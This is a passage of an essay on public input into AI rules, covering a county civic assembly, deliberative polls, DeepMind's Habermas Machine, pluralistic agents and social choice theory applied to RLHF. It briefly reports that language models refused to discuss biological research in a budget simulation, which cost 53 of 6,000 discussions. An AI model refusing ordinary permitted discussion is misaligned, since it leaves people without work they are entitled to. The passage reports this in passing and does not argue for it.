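They also decided who could give evidence. No county employee spoke, although the members were writing rules for county employees. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Councilmember Nate Nehring, who sponsored the resolution supporting the assembly, had wanted the IT department to attend. One speaker ran Civic Marketplace, a company in the government purchasing business that later supported Barrett and Greene's article about the assembly. Staff could have appeared as witnesses with little threat to the members' independence, and their evidence would have helped the members judge whether a 5% error limit was realistic.

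Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the council agreed, before the assembly met, to receive and respond to its proposals. HeraldNet's editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt, which it would not, and why. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that members presented their report on July 8 and the council recognized their work. Councilmember Jared Mead had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away. New America's announcement of a public discussion on November 2, with Nehring and Mead among the speakers, mentions the 35 recommendations but no law based on them. As of early December, there was no public sign of an ordinance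 or a point-by-point response.

### Forums that companies pay for

Companies have sponsored deliberation too, mostly through Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the lab's method, deliberative polling, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same questionnaire again. The change in answers shows how discussion and information affected people's views. In 2023 Meta and the lab held such a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025 the lab announced a forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

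Deliberative polling handles far more people than an assembly and measures changes of opinion more cleanly. But participants respond to proposals the organizers wrote, while the members in Snohomish County wrote their own. A sponsor can therefore learn in detail how people want an AI agent to ask for permission without learning whether they want the agent. Outside advisers who review the briefing material can catch a biased description of an option, but they are less likely to notice that an option is missing.

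### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies and forums need facilitators, who are expensive. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team tested whether a language model could do part of a facilitator's work. Tessler and colleagues described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

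Small groups, typically of five people, considered questions about British politics and society. Each member wrote a private opinion. The model drafted many candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick the drafts that members saw. Members then criticized the leading statement, the model revised it in response, and the members chose between the results.

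The experiments involved 5,734 participants. Group members preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards, and the revised statements reflected minority criticisms instead of simply repeating the majority view. An online assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

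A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The system didn't check facts or bring in evidence, so a group could converge on a false belief. Group members read a summary of their disagreement but never spoke to each other, which removes much of what Habermas valued in discussion. A model designed to win wide approval may also produce wording that everyone can accept because it commits them to very little.

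Later work uses AI either to support discussion between people or to take part in their place. Washington, D.C.'s technology office took the first approach in 2025, when it deployed a platform called Deliberation.io. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) take the second in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, on the grounds that the Habermas Machine and similar tools still need a person to supply every contribution when it is wanted.

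### Agents that deliberate for people

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built what they call pluralistic agents. Each agent is a language model that interviews a person about a policy question, then represents that person in a text discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round. After each round, a separate model, the Policy Writer, revises a draft policy.

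The team began with simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written to match the American population. In 1,000 trial discussions, these simulated people drafted rules for "swarms" of AI agents working together. They proposed some inventive ideas, such as protections for agents that report another agent's misconduct, but every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. The task was too easy because a written policy can include something for everyone. The researchers therefore switched to a task that involved dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

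The main simulation started 6,000 budget discussions and lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, which left 5,947. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying models, and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here each *p* is the percentage the person wanted for a priority, and each *g* is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got an even split of 25 each would score 80. One person's score may be high just because others happened to agree, but with random assignment, differences in average score between instructions reflect the instructions.

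Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating exact figures helped, and honest figures helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later did better. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

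Organizers can easily fix some of this by rotating the speaking order, capping the length of messages and giving everyone the same model. Uncooperativeness is harder to fix, because a person with strong views may reasonably want a stubborn agent. People who don't learn to make their agents uncooperative will lose influence to those who do, much as confident speakers dominate a public meeting. If everyone learns to do it, the advantage disappears and the discussions get worse.

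The researchers then recruited Americans through an online research platform, with quotas to match the population. They excluded 68 people for failing an attention check, which left 746. Each person tried three processes in random order, on different topics. In "direct discussion", the person debated with four AI agents that played other people. In "pluralistic agents", an agent spoke for the person. In "single AI", one model interviewed the person, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI.

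Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches one of their three measures of satisfaction, and the other two give lower shares. The table shows each process's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Measure | Pluralistic agents | Direct discussion | Share of gap recovered |
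|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The fairness gap was small, and the ratings for agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly. More importantly, "direct discussion" meant one person talking with four machines. Nobody deliberated with other people, so the experiment cannot show how much of a real assembly's value the agents would recover. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to being represented by an agent.

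Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Those with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, which gives a company that sells such agents a reason to make them stubborn. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. People changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. The difference is small, but it suggests a drawback of using agents, which is that an agent can keep arguing for the views its owner held in the interview when the owner might have changed them during a discussion.

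Anthis and colleagues want agents to extend human participation, not replace it, and think they are especially promising for topics that require long training or confidential information. An agent could read a company's private safety records and argue about them on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see them. But that person could not check what the agent had read or whether it had argued well, and would have to trust whoever ran the discussion, which might be the same company the public was supposed to oversee.

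## Combining conflicting rankings into one choice

Once people have stated their views, someone has to choose an aggregation rule, and different rules can pick different winners from the same views. Most of the theory starts from rankings, which show that a person prefers one option to another but not by how much. Many of the difficulties come from this missing information.

### Majority cycles

Suppose a panel of three must decide when a chatbot company should contact the police. The options are no referrals, a narrow rule covering only imminent threats, and a broad rule covering any threat.

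| Choice | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | None | Narrow | Broad |
| 2nd | Narrow | Broad | None |
| 3rd | Broad | None | Narrow |

Ana puts privacy first. Bob wants referrals and would rather have too many than none. Carla thinks a company that reads private chats should either act on every threat it finds or stop reading the chats. Ana and Carla prefer none to narrow, Ana and Bob prefer narrow to broad, and Bob and Carla prefer broad to none. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in the 1780s. The panel has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

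The chair can exploit the cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If the panel votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so a chair who wants the broad rule can get it by scheduling it last.

Cycles cannot occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. Carla doesn't fit that pattern because her last choice is the middle option. A chatbot's possible replies rarely fit on one line, since they differ in many ways, such as tone, length and frankness. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how people's rankings vary, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of replies grows. The proof divides the replies into groups of three, each with some fixed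 chance of containing a cycle. If three voters rank at random, that chance is 1 in 18, so a cycle among 300 replies is about 99.7% likely. But people don't rank at random, and a cycle among three poor replies hardly matters if another reply beats them all.

Real data also contain cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters that rank language models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects on a standard test. But the search covered every trio of measures, and a single cycle was enough to count a subject, so the figure doesn't show that most comparisons are cyclical. Because the voters are measures, the result also isn't direct evidence about people.

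### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can avoid all such problems. He considered rules that accept any set of individual rankings of three or more options and always produce one collective ranking. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, summarize the three further conditions:

- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
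- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone places a third.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single person's ranking always becomes the collective ranking.

No rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a ranking and also meet three conditions: it ranks one option above another when everyone does, its order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking always decides the result. Majority voting on each pair meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count, which scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot, always produces a ranking (with possible ties), but adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Copying one person's ranking every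 time meets the first two conditions but makes that person a dictator.

Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can handle every possible disagreement perfectly. Majority voting works well when the votes don't form a cycle, and it always works for two options. Arrow's conditions also don't cover rules that use chance or rules that account for how strongly people feel, although comparing the strength of different people's feelings is difficult. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) reject the conclusion that decisions cannot rely on direct public input, because the properties worth having depend on the decision. A company that cited the theorem as a reason to decide alone would violate Arrow's condition that no single party dictate the outcome.

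### How RLHF counts votes

The formula that RLHF uses to turn the gap between two answers' scores into a chance of preference is called the Bradley-Terry model. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), r(a) for the score of answer *a*, and p(a, b) for the share of annotators who preferred *a* to answer *b*. Training looks for the scores that minimize this loss, added up over all pairs:

L = −Σ [p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))]

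At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives, for every answer *a*:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), adding over all other answers *b*

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is the number it actually had, which is its Borda count. Both are divided by the number of annotators.

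The last step is to show that a higher Borda count means a higher score. Comparing each answer with itself as well adds one half to every answer's predicted wins. Each answer's predicted total is then the same increasing function of its own score, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell published this result for RLHF in 2023.

The derivation assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often, collect plenty of data and let each answer take any score. If some pairs are compared more often than others, an answer can score higher because it faced weak opponents. Dai and Fleisig also point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators see a small sample of answers and the reward model must score answers nobody has compared. Real RLHF therefore only approximates a Borda election. The idea extends beyond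 RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, describes loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules.

### A vote on three colors

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the consequences with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green.

Red beats two colors on two ballots and one color on three ballots, so its Borda count is 7. Blue beats two colors on three ballots and none on the other two, so its count is 6. Green's count is 2. Red wins, although blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the other colors by three votes to two.

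Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these ballots gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares what those scores predict with how people voted.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's total is 140% in both columns, as the derivation requires. But the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue. No choice of its three scores reproduces all the results, so it makes up for underestimating red against green by overestimating red against blue.

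The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. After RLHF, it answered "red" almost every time, but when they offered only red and blue, it answered "blue" almost every time. They had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so a commercial system would probably give a less extreme mix of answers.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think red is the wrong answer because a majority wants blue, but this is less obvious than the experiment makes it look. The effect of green supports their view. All five people think green is worse than red, so nobody has a reason to choose it, yet including it changes the winner. Whoever decides which answers to compare can therefore change the result, and in RLHF those answers may simply be the ones a model happened to generate.

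On the other hand, two of the five people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, average satisfaction is 0.7 with red and 0.6 with blue. A chatbot also applies its defaults to everyone over thousands of topics. If the same 60% got their first choice on all of them, the other 40% would have little reason to accept the arrangement.

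But the comparison reverses if the three blue supporters barely prefer red to green. If red is worth only 0.1 to them, its average falls to 0.46. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the ballots can determine which color would satisfy people more. Red is a defensible compromise here, but RLHF selects it because of which options happened to be available. Developers who want compromises should choose a rule for that purpose.

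### Unanimity and majorities in reward models

People who disagree about whether majorities should prevail might still agree that a reward model should respect unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines both requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to reproduce the majority's preferences whenever those preferences form a proper ranking and the reward model is able to reproduce it. An ordinary Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but, as the colors show, not majority consistency.

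Ge and colleagues prove that standard training can violate both if the reward model is linear, meaning it scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. This holds for a wide class of loss functions, including the one used in RLHF.

Training can reverse a unanimous preference. In a simple example, a reward model scores answers on two features, caution and detail. A larger group of annotators likes both equally, while a smaller group dislikes caution and doesn't care about detail. The groups disagree about almost every comparison in the data, and the weights that fit best in this example reward caution and ignore detail. If two answers are almost identical, but one gains slightly more in detail than it loses in caution, both groups prefer that one, yet the reward model gives it the lower score. Because the answers are so similar, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

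As a remedy, Ge and colleagues propose a rule based on Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Their version considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it places the option with the most wins as high as possible, then the option with the next most, and so on. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it searches through rankings instead of minimizing a loss, so developers cannot simply add it to their existing training.

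In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) keep the usual kind of training and look for other repairs. They apply the theory to training with written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. A violation of Pareto optimality then means an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher.

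Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model can still violate Pareto optimality, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with a single hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. In theory, changing the data works better. A linear reward model will satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction in which answers can differ equally, and all the differences have the same size. Equal coverage isn't enough if the sizes vary. Real data are far less even than this, so developers would have to reweight their comparisons or collect more of the rare kinds.

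The majority consistency axiom fails even with ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. If 51% of votes favor one side and 49% the other, the axiom requires the reward model to follow the 51%, and to reverse completely if two percentage points of the vote switch sides. Many people would prefer something in between.

These proofs rely on examples built to make training fail, so they don't show how often a commercial reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Hundreds of annotators are also rarely unanimous. The results matter more for a model trained on a handful of principles, which agree fairly often.

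Reward models that distinguish answers more finely may run into more cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Fitting any one of these preferences requires a score gap of about 0.69, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so no set of scores can fit all three. A cruder model that cannot distinguish two of the answers avoids the cycle, but it gives different answers the same score. In tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, models with an intermediate level of detail often had the lowest total error.

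### Distortion

Instead of debating axioms, one can ask how much satisfaction a rule sacrifices because it sees only comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each answer gives each user a utility between 0 and 1, which nobody observes. They define:

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility achieved

A rule's distortion measures its worst result over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half of what they could have had.

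The model allows for inconsistent choices. A user picks answer *a* over answer *b* with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where *u* is that user's utility and β measures how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 1, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 73% of the time. At β = 10, a user picks the better answer 73% of the time when the utility gap is just 0.1, and almost never picks a worthless answer over a perfect one.

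Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most:

[(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))]²

At β = 1 this is about 1.17, so users get at least 85% of the best possible average. At β = 10 it is about 25, which guarantees them only 4%. The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. People who barely care choose more erratically than people who care a lot, but when everyone chooses reliably, a mild preference looks the same as a strong one.

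Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, improved the bound for large β to twice the expression in square brackets, which gives about 10 at β = 10. At β = 1 their bound is about 2.2, so the 2025 result is still better there. For large β, the Borda count's true worst case is close to β.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 10 and 32% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The other 68% get nothing from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority picks A almost every time, and the majority picks it about 27% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also even, so no rule can identify A from the data, although its average utility is 0.32 and every other answer's is 0.07. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that, if each user makes only one comparison,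 no rule can guarantee a distortion below the expression in the square brackets. That expression is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10.

RLHF can do much worse than the Borda count because developers limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, most users love the first of three answers, but the original model almost never produces it and the limit prevents training from making it common. The choice is therefore between the other two. A large majority gets a little utility from one, and a tiny minority loves the other. Most comparisons in the data are against the first answer, and the minority's favorite wins these slightly more often than the other remaining answer does. It therefore gets the higher score, and RLHF chooses it although it is worth almost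 nothing to the average user.

If developers choose the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β. These are worst cases, and the exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match. Developers could reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of the model's typical answers.

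### Maximal lotteries

The rule with the lowest possible distortion in this setting, called a maximal lottery, chooses an option by a weighted random draw. Suppose 100 people vote on the police referral rules, and 35 share Ana's ranking, 40 Bob's and 25 Carla's. No referrals beats the narrow rule by 20 votes, the narrow rule beats the broad rule by 50, and the broad rule beats no referrals by 30. The maximal lottery then gives no referrals a 50% chance of being chosen, the narrow rule 30% and the broad rule 20%.

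These numbers come from a game like rock-paper-scissors. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option has more support wins the margin from the other. Against a player who always names "none", the lottery gains 30 votes with probability 20% and loses 20 votes with probability 30%, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against the other two options. More generally, if *M* is the table of margins, a lottery π is maximal when πᵀMπ′ ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′, meaning that no other lottery has more support on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always picks it.

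Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that this is the only rule using chance that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions, given some assumptions about how people compare lotteries. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, approximates it by training a language model to produce answers that people prefer to those of a rival model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a related method on their colors. The model answered "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was available. When the preferences formed a cycle, it gave each color about a third of the time, while RLHF arbitrarily settled on green every time.

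The table compares several rules at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues proved the figure for maximal lotteries, and the rest come from Alipour and Goyal.

| Rule | How it chooses | Worst-case distortion at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | Draws from a mix that no alternative beats on average | 5 |
| Borda count | Most wins added up over all ballots | At most 10 |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head majority votes won | At most 10 |
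| Plurality | Most first choices | At least about half the number of options, for up to some 22,000 options |
| Random dictator | One random voter's first choice | Grows in proportion to the number of options |

If the company in the police example held a new lottery for each case, two users who wrote the same threat could get different treatment. Drawing once and publishing the result would fix that, but few people would accept a random draw as the reason for a safety policy. Randomness is much less of a problem for a request such as a bedtime story, where language models already vary their answers. For policies, it may be better to combine the rankings into a set of permitted options and leave the final choice to an accountable person.

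Maximal lotteries also give minorities nothing when there is a Condorcet winner, even if it wins by a single vote. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this by letting the answer depend on who is asking. If half of users want one answer and half want another, any single answer or lottery satisfies people 50% of the time on average, while giving each half its favorite satisfies everyone. The method takes a list of possibly overlapping groups and simultaneously gives each one the guarantee that Nash learning gives only the population as a whole. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

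Somebody has to choose the groups in advance, and the company has to know which users belong to them. More importantly, the approach works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. Users cannot each have their own rule on police referrals, because the rule exists partly to protect other people.

### Strategic voting

All these results assume that people answer honestly, but the five voters have good reason not to. If the three blue supporters dishonestly rank red last, red's Borda count drops to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. The two red supporters prefer green to blue, so they can respond by dishonestly ranking green first. Green then wins with 7, although all five voters prefer red to green.

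In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule that doesn't use chance, and under which any of three or more options can win, is open to this kind of manipulation unless it makes one voter a dictator. Dai and Fleisig consider manipulation less pressing for RLHF, because the number of possible answers is enormous and RLHF produces a scoring system rather than a single winner. That seems right for a contractor who sees a few dozen pairs of answers and cannot tell what effect their choices will have. The argument is less reassuring for a public consultation on a known question, where organized groups can coordinate their answers, or for feedback from users of a live product.

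*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a trade-off between discouraging lies and training the best model for the people who gave the feedback. Its proposed method uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the median labeler's reward, because one person's exaggeration can shift an average a lot but hardly moves a median. Labelers can still gain slightly by lying, though less as the amount of data grows, and the guarantee covers only linear rewards. A median also takes less account than an average does of a minority with a great deal at stake.

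People can also manipulate a vote by adding options. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, rank the models with the same Bradley-Terry method as RLHF. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows that a developer can raise a model's rank through strategic nomination, which means choosing which other models to enter. A modified Borda count that weights each model by its place on a voter's ballot is meant to reduce this advantage. It needs complete ballots, but each visitor compares only a few models, so the method pools visitors into groups large enough to cover every model. The new weights also change some of the original rankings even when nobody is cheating.

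### Disagreement and noise

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 annotators prefer a cautious medical answer to a frank one. This could be because everyone leans slightly toward caution and would pick the cautious answer about 73% of the time, or because 73 firmly want the cautious answer and 27 firmly want the frank one. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases, but the cautious answer would disappoint hardly anyone in the first case and more than a quarter of people in the second.

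*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal the different types of annotator behind them, however many comparisons developers collect, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers. These rankings cost more because they take annotators longer.

The opposite mistake is to treat noise as disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators have no settled opinion on the question they are asked and make up an answer on the spot. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. For those prompts, choosing whom to filter out mattered at least as much as choosing between Borda and Copeland would have.

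Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leans in a particular direction, so filtering it out changes the balance of opinion as well as the amount of noise. Some inconsistent annotators may be careless, but others may be torn between two values they hold. Asking some annotators the same question again a week later, and asking for their reasons, would help to tell the two groups apart before anyone counts the votes.

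## Turning public views into limits on what a system may do

The Borda count and the maximal lottery both pick a winner, but setting limits on an AI system doesn't require one. The public only has to decide which responses to forbid. For example, when a user describes a shooting, a chatbot could reasonably give a helpline number or ask whether anyone is in danger. A company can permit both and let the model choose.

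Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study decisions of this kind, which they call collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The result is a permissible set, which can contain any number of options, including none. An election, by contrast, produces a winner even when most voters think every candidate unfit. For a hiring filter, an empty set would mean that the employer shouldn't use any of the proposed versions. A chatbot has to respond to a message in some way, even if only by refusing to answer, so refusals belong on the list of options.

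Each option in the permissible set has to be acceptable by itself, because whoever chooses from the set later may choose any of them. A set that offers something to everyone isn't good enough if it also includes something one group finds intolerable. Dong and colleagues also want every prohibition to be traceable, so that a developer can find out whose objections, or which better option, ruled a behavior out.

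### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest rule is an approval threshold. With *n* people and a threshold α, a behavior passes if at least αn of them approve of it. Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that judge each behavior without regard to the others, given a few basic requirements such as treating all voters alike. Adding one behavior to the ballot therefore can't change the verdict on another. But because a threshold counts only approvals, it gives the same result whether the remaining voters have mild, unrelated objections or all belong to a group that the behavior would harm.

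Group-aware consensus, the score Polis uses to find statements with support in every opinion group, multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

GAC(c) = P(agree with c | group 1) × P(agree with c | group 2) × …

Each *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of that group votes "agree". The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if any group has no one who agrees. The score becomes a limit once someone picks a cut-off. The formula doesn't account for group size, so a group of 30 can lower the score as much as a group of 3,000. A "pass" also lowers the score as much as a "disagree", so a group's confusion about a statement counts against the statement as much as an objection does.

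The third rule, the Disapproval Veto Core, lets a group of people block a share of the options in proportion to the group's share of the population. Out of *n* people, a group *S* with |S| members blocks option *c* if:

1. every member of *S* disapproves of *c*; and
2. the share of options that all members of *S* prefer to *c* is greater than 1 − |S|/n.

The core contains every option that no group blocks. Nobody has to define the groups in advance, because any set of people who meet both conditions can block an option, even if they have nothing else in common.

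The rule adapts the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 and which has only the second condition. Ianovski and Kondratev's *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) describes Moulin's main result, that groups can have this much veto power and at least one option will always remain unblocked. Dong and colleagues added the first condition so that people cannot help block an option they find acceptable just because they prefer others.

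### Ten people and ten behaviors

Suppose ten people consider ten things a chatbot might do when a user mentions violence. One, automatic referral, sends the conversation to the police before any staff have read it. Seven people approve of it because it is fast. Three disapprove and rank it last, perhaps because the police once came to their homes over a misunderstanding.

A 50% threshold allows automatic referral, since 70% approve. If the seven who approve and the three who object are the two opinion groups, group-aware consensus is 7/7 × 0/3 = 0, so automatic referral fails any cut-off above zero. (Polis adds two imaginary votes to each group, one of them an agreement, so that a handful of votes cannot produce such an extreme score. This would raise the result to about 0.18.) The veto core also blocks automatic referral. Under its rule, three people in ten can block a behavior if they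 all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set is more than 70% of the behaviors. The three objectors all prefer the other nine behaviors, which are 90% of the total.

Now suppose the three still disapprove of automatic referral but rank it fifth, below the same four behaviors. The share falls to 0.4, so the veto core allows automatic referral. The threshold and the consensus score stay the same because neither uses the rankings. It makes sense for the veto core's result to change, because people who disapprove of their fifth choice also disapprove of everything they rank below it. The three now object to six of the ten behaviors, and 30% of the population cannot expect to block 60% of the options.

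To block a behavior, objectors also have to agree on which alternatives are better. If all three rank automatic referral ninth and put the same behavior last, they share eight preferred alternatives and can block referral, but if each puts a different behavior last, they share only six and cannot. The veto core therefore protects a minority who prefer the same alternatives, but does much less for people who disagree about the alternatives and may be just as unhappy.

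### Giving majorities a veto too

The Disapproval Veto Core has a serious gap as a safety limit because it always permits at least one option, even if everyone disapproves of all of them. Adding people who disapprove of a behavior can also cause the rule to permit it. In the panel of ten, the three people who disapprove of automatic referral rank it ninth and agree on what is worst, so the rule forbids it. If six more people join who also disapprove of automatic referral but rank it fifth, the rule permits it, although nine of the 16 members now disapprove. The original three are now 3 of 16, so to block it they must agree that more than 81% of the options are better, and they agree on only 80%. The newcomers prefer too few alternatives to block it themselves or to help the three do so.

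One repair is to multiply everyone's veto power. Doubling it lets any majority block whatever it disapproves of, but it also lets a cohesive 10% of the population block 20% of the options. Dong and colleagues prefer a rule they call the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which makes a group's power depend on how many people approve of the option in question. A group *S* whose members all disapprove of *c* blocks it if:

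|S| / s(c) > 1 − (share of options that all members of S prefer to c)

Here s(c) is the number of people who approve of *c*. The rule also excludes any option that nobody approves of. In the ten-person case, seven people approve of automatic referral, so the three objectors have a power of 3/7, or 43%, instead of 30%. They can block it if the options that all three rank above it make up more than 57% of the total, instead of 70%. If more people disapprove of an option than approve of it, the left side is greater than 1 and those who disapprove can block the option however they rank it.

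In a population of *n*, a group of *s* people can veto a share s/(n − s) of the options when everyone outside the group approves. That share is about 11% for a group of 10% of the population and 82% for a group of 45%. Compared with the Disapproval Veto Core, this gives small minorities little extra veto power and groups close to half much more. The table applies all the rules to the ten-person case, assuming the three objectors ranked the same behaviors above automatic referral.

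| Where the three rank automatic referral | 50% threshold | Group-aware consensus | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Allows | 0 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Seventh | Allows | 0 | Allows | Blocks |
| Fifth | Allows | 0 | Allows | Allows |

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied the rules to five datasets. In the one closest to AI oversight, OpenAI's CoVal, people ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. The political data came from election surveys in which people approved of candidates and also scored or ranked them. For kidney allocation, the researchers used the importance that 301 people gave to eight features of a patient to work out how those people would rank 100 invented patients. They did something similar with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose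 whom a self-driving car should spare, but treated each country as a voter. The fifth dataset was fully synthetic.

The table counts the cases in which a rule permitted at least one option that broke the principle it ignores.

| Dataset | Cases | 50% threshold permitted an option a group could veto | Disapproval Veto Core permitted an option most people disapproved of |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
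| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |
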